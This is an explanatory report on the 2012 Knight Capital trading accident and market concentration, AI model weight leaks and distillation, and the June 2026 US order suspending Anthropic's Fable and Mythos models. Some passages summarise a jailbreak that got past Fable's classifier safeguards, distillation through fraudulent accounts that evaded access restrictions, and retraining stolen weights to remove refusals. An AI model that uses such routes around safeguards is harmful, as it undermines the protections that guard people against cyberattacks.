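The fullest account of the accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

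The program that failed, SMARS, was a router that took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after the parent was complete if somebody had switched it on.

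In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail orders, which was to begin on 1 August. The programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would start the new function instead. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

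At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight's staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which continuously sent child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that record. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop could still act but no longer sensed the results.

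Senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading, and its monitoring screen didn't show the limit. The firm also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the flag to start Power Peg on those servers too.

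The technicians had misdiagnosed the fault. SMARS had not adapted to resist them, as a machine pursuing a goal might have. By the time Knight stopped the orders, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about as many as the firm usually made in a day, and had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

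In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. Knight had great influence over the market that morning but could not use it for anything.

The firm first announced a loss of $440 million, or about $10 million a minute (Popper, 2012). Its annual report later put the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $468.1 million including legal and other costs.

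### The price of the rescue

Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Customers sent their orders elsewhere, and the firm needed money before its remaining partners stopped doing business with it.

On 6 August Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that six firms had invested $400 million. The investment bank Jefferies organised the deal. The other investors included the private equity firm Blackstone, the broker TD Ameritrade, which was one of Knight's customers, and Getco, a rival market maker. The six firms received preferred shares that paid 2% a year and were convertible into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Knight's shares had traded at around $12 in July (Fox Business, *Knight Capital Agrees to Sweetened $1.4B Buyout from Getco*).

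The $400 million bought about 267 million shares at $1.50 each. The trade publication HousingWire reported that this amounted to 73% of the company. The existing owners' share had fallen to 27% in less than a week. The rescue also cost Knight $40.5 million in fees and expenses. Blackstone, TD Ameritrade and one of Getco's investors each got a seat on the board, while Joyce stayed in charge.

Many of the customers who left Knight soon returned. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that Knight's volume, excluding the faulty trades, fell by just over a third between July and August. The whole market's volume fell by just under 10%, so Knight's share of trading dropped by about a quarter. The old shareholders never got their stake back, although by December Knight was again executing about 10% of US share trading, according to Fox Business' *Getco to buy Knight Capital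 in $1.4 billion deal*.

### From Getco to Virtu

In late November Getco made an unsolicited offer for Knight. Virtu, another electronic trading firm, made a competing offer and raised it to $3.20 a share in cash. Getco won in December by offering $3.75 in cash or one share in the merged company for each Knight share. At $3.75, the rescuers' 267 million shares were worth about $1 billion, two and a half times what they had paid four months earlier, although they agreed to take cash for no more than half of their shares. Getco received five of the nine board seats, and its chief executive ran the new company, KCG Holdings, from July 2013.

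The merger also made KCG the largest designated market maker on the New York Stock Exchange. Such firms are responsible for keeping trading orderly in particular stocks, and GETCO and Knight Capital Group (2013) put their combined total at about 1,551 securities. Three years later, KCG sold this business to Citadel Securities, the market-making firm linked to the hedge fund Citadel, which announced that the purchase would make it the exchange's largest designated market maker (Citadel Securities, 2016).

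Virtu bought the rest of KCG in July 2017, in a cash deal it valued at about $1.4 billion (Virtu Financial, 2017). It expected net savings of $208 million within two years (Mizrahi, *Virtu Financial Buys KCG Holdings for $1.4 Billion*, 2017). Jefferies, still KCG's largest shareholder, committed 24.5% of the votes to the sale (Cleary Gottlieb, *$1.4 Billion Merger of KCG Holdings and Virtu Financial*, 2017).

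### A rule already in force

In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident. The market access rule requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have automatic controls that block orders if they exceed preset financial limits or look like errors or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The whole rule was in force by the end of November 2011.

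Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Joyce's certificate for 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting mistake he did not notice. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used test data in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

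In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine its software and controls. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to consider whether their own controls were adequate. In 2014 the SEC adopted technology standards for exchanges and some other trading systems, but these did not cover ordinary market making.

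Rules like these tend to favour large firms, because writing and testing a control costs about the same no matter how many orders pass through it. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $500 million, but 10% for a firm with $50 million. Knight's annual report listed the market access rule among regulations that could hurt its business.

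But Knight was one of the firms that could best afford to comply. It spent tens of millions of dollars a year on technology, and the SEC concluded that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented the accident. There is also little sign that this rule drove other firms out of the business. Banks that left complained about stricter capital requirements, which were a response to the 2008 financial crisis, not to Knight.

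### Whether the accident concentrated the industry

Market making was already a hard business in 2012. Competition had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, and Knight's annual report described staying profitable as "extremely difficult for many firms". Getco's share of US stock trading fell from about 19% in 2009 to about 3% in the second quarter of 2013, according to Themis Trading's *Some Things We Learned From The GETCO 8-K* (2013).

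The merger itself had a modest effect on concentration. Combining a firm that has 10% of trading with one that has 3% adds 2 × 0.10 × 0.03, or 0.006, to the sum of squared shares. If the effective number of holders had been 10 before the merger, it would have fallen to about 9.4.

Other firms left the business without any such accident. Citigroup bought Automated Trading Desk, a pioneer of automated market making, for $680 million in 2007 and sold its assets to Citadel Securities in 2016. Credit Suisse and Wells Fargo had stopped handling retail orders the year before. Bullock and Rennison (2016), in *Citadel Securities in Automated Trading Desk deal*, reported that Citadel Securities had about a third of retail share volume and that UBS, with 17%, was the only large bank still competing for it. The consultant Larry Tabb told them that banks were finding it harder to keep up the necessary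 investment.

These departures suggest that the industry would have become more concentrated even if the technician had updated all eight servers. It is less clear that Knight would have disappeared. Its market-making division earned $256 million before tax in 2011, on revenue of $704 million. Revenue fell to $61 million in 2012, or about $519 million without the August trading loss. That was still a quarter less than the year before, but part of the decline came from customers leaving after the accident, and another $35 million came from Facebook's troubled stock market debut. Knight was weakening, but it did not need a rescue before August and might have bought some of its competitors. The accident probably affected which firms were absorbed, and when, more than how many survived.

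Most of Knight's customers came back, and its business then passed to the company's buyer. This also shows that a failed leader's share need not be divided proportionally among all its rivals, the way it was in the invented example of four holders.

The concentration has lasted. *Competition for Retail Order Flow and Market Quality* (Hu and Murphy, 2023) found that two market makers executed 70% of retail orders between 2017 and 2021. In its December 2022 proposal, *Order Competition Rule*, the SEC calculated that six firms received more than 90% of the orders that individual investors wanted executed immediately. Two of the six handled about 66% of the group's volume. Even if those two were the same size and the other four split the rest equally, the effective number of holders would still be only about four.

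Hu and Murphy linked this concentration to worse prices for investors, and used outages at market makers during the "meme stock" frenzy to test whether concentration was the cause. The SEC acknowledged that these firms usually offered better prices than the exchanges did, but it proposed making firms compete for each order in an auction because it thought investors would do better still. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

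Virtu still ranked second in September 2025, when it traded 16.8 billion securities for retail investors and Citadel Securities traded 28.9 billion, according to Global Trading's *HRT and SIG execution quality steady in busier September market*. But Global Trading's *SIG & HRT lead 2025 retail volume and execution-quality gains* (2025) reported that two challengers, Susquehanna and Hudson River Trading, had each increased their volume by more than a third between January and July.

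## AI models that were leaked, copied or given away

In March 2023 one of Meta's newest AI models leaked, a week after Meta had started choosing which researchers would get it, and anyone could download it for free. Since then other models have leaked, American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying theirs, and many developers, including Meta, have given models away. Many more people can now use advanced AI, but they have not gained power equally, because a model is of limited use without enough computers.

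### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It was a set of language models, the kind of AI that produces text, and the largest had 65 billion weights. Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts during training, and they make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Most companies therefore keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, but Meta shared LLaMA's with researchers it approved case by case.

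On 3 March somebody posted a download link for Meta's LLaMA model on the anonymous forum 4chan, and copies quickly spread through file-sharing networks, CyberScoop reported. Somebody also asked Meta to add the link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta sent takedown requests but could not get every copy removed.

Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer got the smallest LLaMA running on a laptop. Stanford researchers turned the same version into Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, by training it further on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, even though people with worse intentions could use the leaked LLaMA.

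In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, and let most businesses use it free of charge. The timing suggests that the leak changed Meta's mind. Meta had just watched outsiders improve its earlier model for free, and had learned how hard it was to limit a release to chosen researchers.

But Meta had reasons to publish its models even without the leak. It had already released most versions of an earlier language model, OPT, in 2022. It also made its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main product as they would have undercut OpenAI's. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the policy in a 2024 essay. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists some of his arguments, including that open models protect users' privacy, that outsiders can check them for dangers, and that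 Meta benefits from other people's improvements. No public document shows that the leak was decisive, though it probably hastened a choice Meta was already inclined to make.

Meta later moved back towards closed models, though it could not take back the ones it had already released. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without its weights, but said it would eventually offer open versions of its new generation.

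### What the recipient still lacks

Developers lose exclusive control of a model if somebody steals its weights or trains a competing model on its answers. They can also give up that control by publishing the weights.

A thief who steals the weights gets the whole model, and the owner may not notice, as with EternalBlue. The thief can also retrain the model to answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. But a thief doesn't get the training data or the staff who could build the next version, and may not have enough computers to make much use of the stolen one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has more than 2 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a single copy would fill the memory of at least 25 Nvidia H100 chips. Serving millions of customers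 or training a better model takes many thousands of chips.

A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. Alpaca's makers did this with OpenAI's model. Developers also routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

The results depend on the student's size and the task. When DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a mathematics test and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9%, against R1's 97.3%. The gaps were wider on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%, the larger student 62.1% and the smaller one 33.8%.

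Distillation also saves computing power, but probably not enough for a poor company to match a rich one. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI estimates, on what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation may let a company do the same work with several times less computing. A fourfold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to two and a half times. The copier would also still need a lot of computing to let its model learn by trial and error, and it would depend on access to the stronger model, which the owner might stop selling.

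When a developer releases a model openly, recipients get the weights legally and can change them within the terms of the licence. They usually don't get the training data, and the developer doesn't have to release the next version. Baidu, a Chinese search company, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 but not those of ERNIE 5.0. Recipients need computers to run the model, just as a thief would, but they can rent them or pay one of several companies that run open models for customers.

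### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

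Anthropic said the companies had bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' questions with those of ordinary customers. It identified the companies through internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

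OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder.

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported Anthropic's accusation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also claimed that Chinese models broke American rules. The Chinese news site 观察者网 later described his claims as groundless in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Western critics pointed out that Anthropic had trained on other people's work too. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

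Only Anthropic can see its own records, and it has an interest in its accusation being believed. It supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued that the copying strengthened the case for those limits because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Still, the accusation is detailed, and the accused companies had an obvious motive.

It is harder to say how much the copying helped. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would have totalled only about 1.2 billion tokens. The alleged copying could have improved MiniMax's models considerably, but it explains little of DeepSeek's progress unless DeepSeek used many accounts that Anthropic missed.

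### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models now come mostly from China. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, combined many tests into one index and found that the best open models have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. The latest figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from 16 October 2026, covers only cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The best open model in that field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

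The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported a British government estimate of the lag in cyber abilities.

| Source | Published | What it measured | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
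| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 |

The British institute had found a delay of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap narrowed. By Epoch AI's general measure, it widened slightly. Differences between tests could explain changes this small. All the estimates may understate the gap, because leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

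How Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends heavily on the task. When it came out in July 2026, it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at designing web pages and similar work, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). American and British government testers then tested its hacking ability. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the targeted software in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

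The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this uneven performance. A copier can learn only from the answers the stronger model gives, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks. The testers had switched these safeguards off. But Moonshot may have had less computing power, or used less of it for cyber training, so the result is weak evidence of copying.

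### Who gains from open weights

People with an open model don't need a supplier's permission to use it. Nobody can raise the price, close their account or withdraw the model from their country. They can adapt it to their work and keep private data on their own machines. This matters more now that open models are good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody had used R1 for anything of economic value, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

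Open models also weaken the companies that sell closed ones, even if customers never download anything. Kimi K3 cost 40% less to use than Claude Opus 4.8, and customers who can switch to a cheaper rival have more bargaining power.

The same freedom helps criminals. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer cannot repair or withdraw a model that runs on somebody else's computers, whereas Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The UK AI Security Institute called the danger from open models' growing cyber abilities "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk from any one model can still shrink over time, and few people worry about LLaMA today, for example. Defenders get better models too, and an old model becomes less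 useful to attackers.

Companies with the most computing power gain most from a free model because they can run more copies of it and use them to speed up their own research. Suppose four hypothetical companies own 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the available computing power. At first only the largest has the model, so the effective number of holders is 1. If the model leaks and each company's share of power over the model's use matches its share of computing power, the number rises to 1/(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.0025), or about 1.9. It would reach 4 only if the companies had equal computing power.

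Access to computing power also varies widely. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Smaller models help those with less computing power. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip could match the best models released a year or less before it. Open weights therefore spread power, but leave the owners of large data centres well ahead.

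### The industry letter and the American exemption

Kimi K3's release made open weights a political issue in Washington, where officials were considering a ban on Chinese models, Tom's Hardware reported. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging policymakers to support open-weight models. They argued that these models would strengthen competition and spread AI's benefits more widely, and that relying only on closed models was not inherently safe because those could also be breached or misused. They wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying through distillation, not sweeping restrictions on the technique.

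Many of the letter's signatories would profit from free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computers. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

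On 4 August the White House told AI companies that its voluntary review of powerful new models would not cover open-weight ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities would go to the government for testing before release. 观察者网, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt from testing. This was a defeat for Amodei, who had wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models.

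The exemption is odd as a safety measure, because a developer can restrict a closed model after discovering a danger, but nobody can recall published weights. Its defenders can argue that the government will usually have tested a stronger closed model first, though only while open models remain months behind. Even then, a test of Claude doesn't show what somebody could do with Kimi K3 after removing its safeguards. The exemption also left the main burden of review on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and spared their competitors that publish weights.

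### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government also wanted to keep control of its most advanced AI. In July, Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also wanted to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

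The draft would ban some exports entirely, including models trained on the most sensitive national data. Others would need a licence. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model's core technology would need one if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, the model had at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranked among the world's ten best. Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and websites, since this would not give them the technology itself.

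The draft would exempt technology that developers had already published. It would therefore not restrict the published versions of Kimi K3, which is above the size limit, or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is among the top ten. ERNIE 5.0 is also above the size limit, but it would not be exempt because Baidu has kept its weights private.

Like the American exemption, this one partly reflects what governments can no longer control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one, because a government can stop a shipment of chips but can't stop people from copying a file.

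A government can also intervene when a developer decides to publish a model. The Chinese draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that some future releases would still need a licence. Companies had to register certain transfers abroad from the day of the announcement, while the ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. If the final rules require permission for new open releases, Chinese officials will gain power over which models the rest of the world can download, but not over the models it already has.

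## The US order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026

A developer can withdraw a model overnight if it runs only on servers the developer controls, but no government can recall a model once its weights are public. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that led the company to cut off all customers worldwide from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Nobody had stolen either model, and Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass. The models were back in less than three weeks, but the government had shown that it could take a leading AI model off the market.

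### How Anthropic chose who got Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. A private company was therefore deciding who got a head start against hackers. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that foreign diplomats were frustrated because only American organisations could take part at first.

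Developers had restricted models before. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use such models for propaganda. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, accepts that there are good reasons to vet users of powerful models, but asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is denied access.

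On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the government a part in these choices if developers agreed. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The NSA director would decide which models were powerful enough, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Under one clause, none of this authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

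According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, instead wanted mandatory testing and wanted the government to have the power to block or reverse a release if outside assessors found unacceptable risks.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved it.

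Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling dangerous hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past such safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

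The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison (2026), whose script sent Fable a greeting every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening, Washington time.

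Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. The department had often used such private letters to stop companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

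The department's power to do this was doubtful. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who use Fable see its answers but not its weights or source code, and that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program too, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

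A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company that faces criminal penalties has good reason to obey an order first and contest it later, so the order can work even if a court might eventually overturn it.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

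| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Anyone | Partners chosen by Anthropic |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | American organisations approved by the government |
| From 1 July | Anyone | The same organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others |

Fable's users got their access back, but Anthropic did not fully regain its power to choose who received Mythos. Even after the controls ended, it was coordinating with the government on when its other partners, including foreign ones, could use Mythos again.

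Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the jailbreak. The company tested several weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests from ordinary customers.

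These are Anthropic's own results, and the company badly wanted its models back. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the government had assessed the risk itself, but he did not describe its findings. If Anthropic is right, the order took Fable away from customers but did little to limit attackers. The models that could do the same work included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department could not switch off.

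Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It would assign staff and computing power to joint research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this extended work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so it did not make the commitments only to get the order lifted. But it made them just after losing its best products for more than two weeks, and shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public.

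### Whether this was licensing

The order convinced some observers that AI companies now needed permission to release their best models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had meant to remove Fable from the whole market and had used export controls because they were available. It said that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but that this was the worst way to provide it, because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold for danger.

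On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats this as evidence that the voluntary framework is not voluntary in practice.

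The Center for American Progress is a long-standing opponent of Trump, but Kessler's testimony supports its argument. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that, unlike licences, letters like the one to Anthropic did not need other departments' approval.

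An ordinary licensing system would publish its criteria, apply to every developer and let companies appeal refusals. The government did not publish the framework it completed in August, and the framework exempted open-weight models. The Center for American Progress worries that such secrecy invites favouritism. Officials could, for instance, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other.

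OpenAI received a request, not an order, and nobody outside the company knows what would have happened if it had refused. Its decision to comply still shows that the threat worked. An informal veto can be as effective as a licensing requirement if companies expect the government to use it. This one could weaken if a court ruled that access to a model is not an export.

The effective number of holders, the usual measure of concentration, doesn't capture this kind of change. If three companies make equally important models and each decides when to release its own, the effective number is 3. Now suppose each release needs the consent of both the company and the government, and each counts as having half the power over it. The government then has half of the total and each company has a sixth. The squares of these shares add up to 1/4 + 3/36, or 1/3, so the effective number is still 3. But the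 largest share has risen from a third to a half, and the government now has a say in every release.

### Whether allies will leave American suppliers

The order treated citizens of allied and rival countries alike. Kerry, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that this will encourage other governments to seek "AI sovereignty", meaning more control over the AI they depend on. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how the NSA collected data from American internet companies. President Barack Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. Foreign customers began looking for suppliers outside the United States, and European courts later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the US.

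Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's commissioner for technological sovereignty, called the Fable order "another wake-up call". RUSI notes that a group of British companies had just announced plans for a fully sovereign British model, and that the EU was proposing measures to build up its own computing infrastructure.

If these efforts succeed, an order that strengthened the American government at home will have spread power among states. But the efforts began before June. Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in about 46 countries, too many for one order to explain. He also thinks no country, not even the United States or China, can make every part of an AI system by itself.

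The Snowden affair offers mixed support for his prediction. It did lasting damage to trust, but thirteen years later European politicians were still complaining about their dependence on American technology. Allies will probably find it easier to adopt open-weight models than to build competitive models of their own. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, this could give Chinese companies more influence abroad.

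### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Some people suspected that the order had less to do with the jailbreak than with a quarrel between Anthropic and the administration. The fullest account of that quarrel is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but insisted on keeping these two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

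Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He told Anthropic's representatives that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department, and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

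Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

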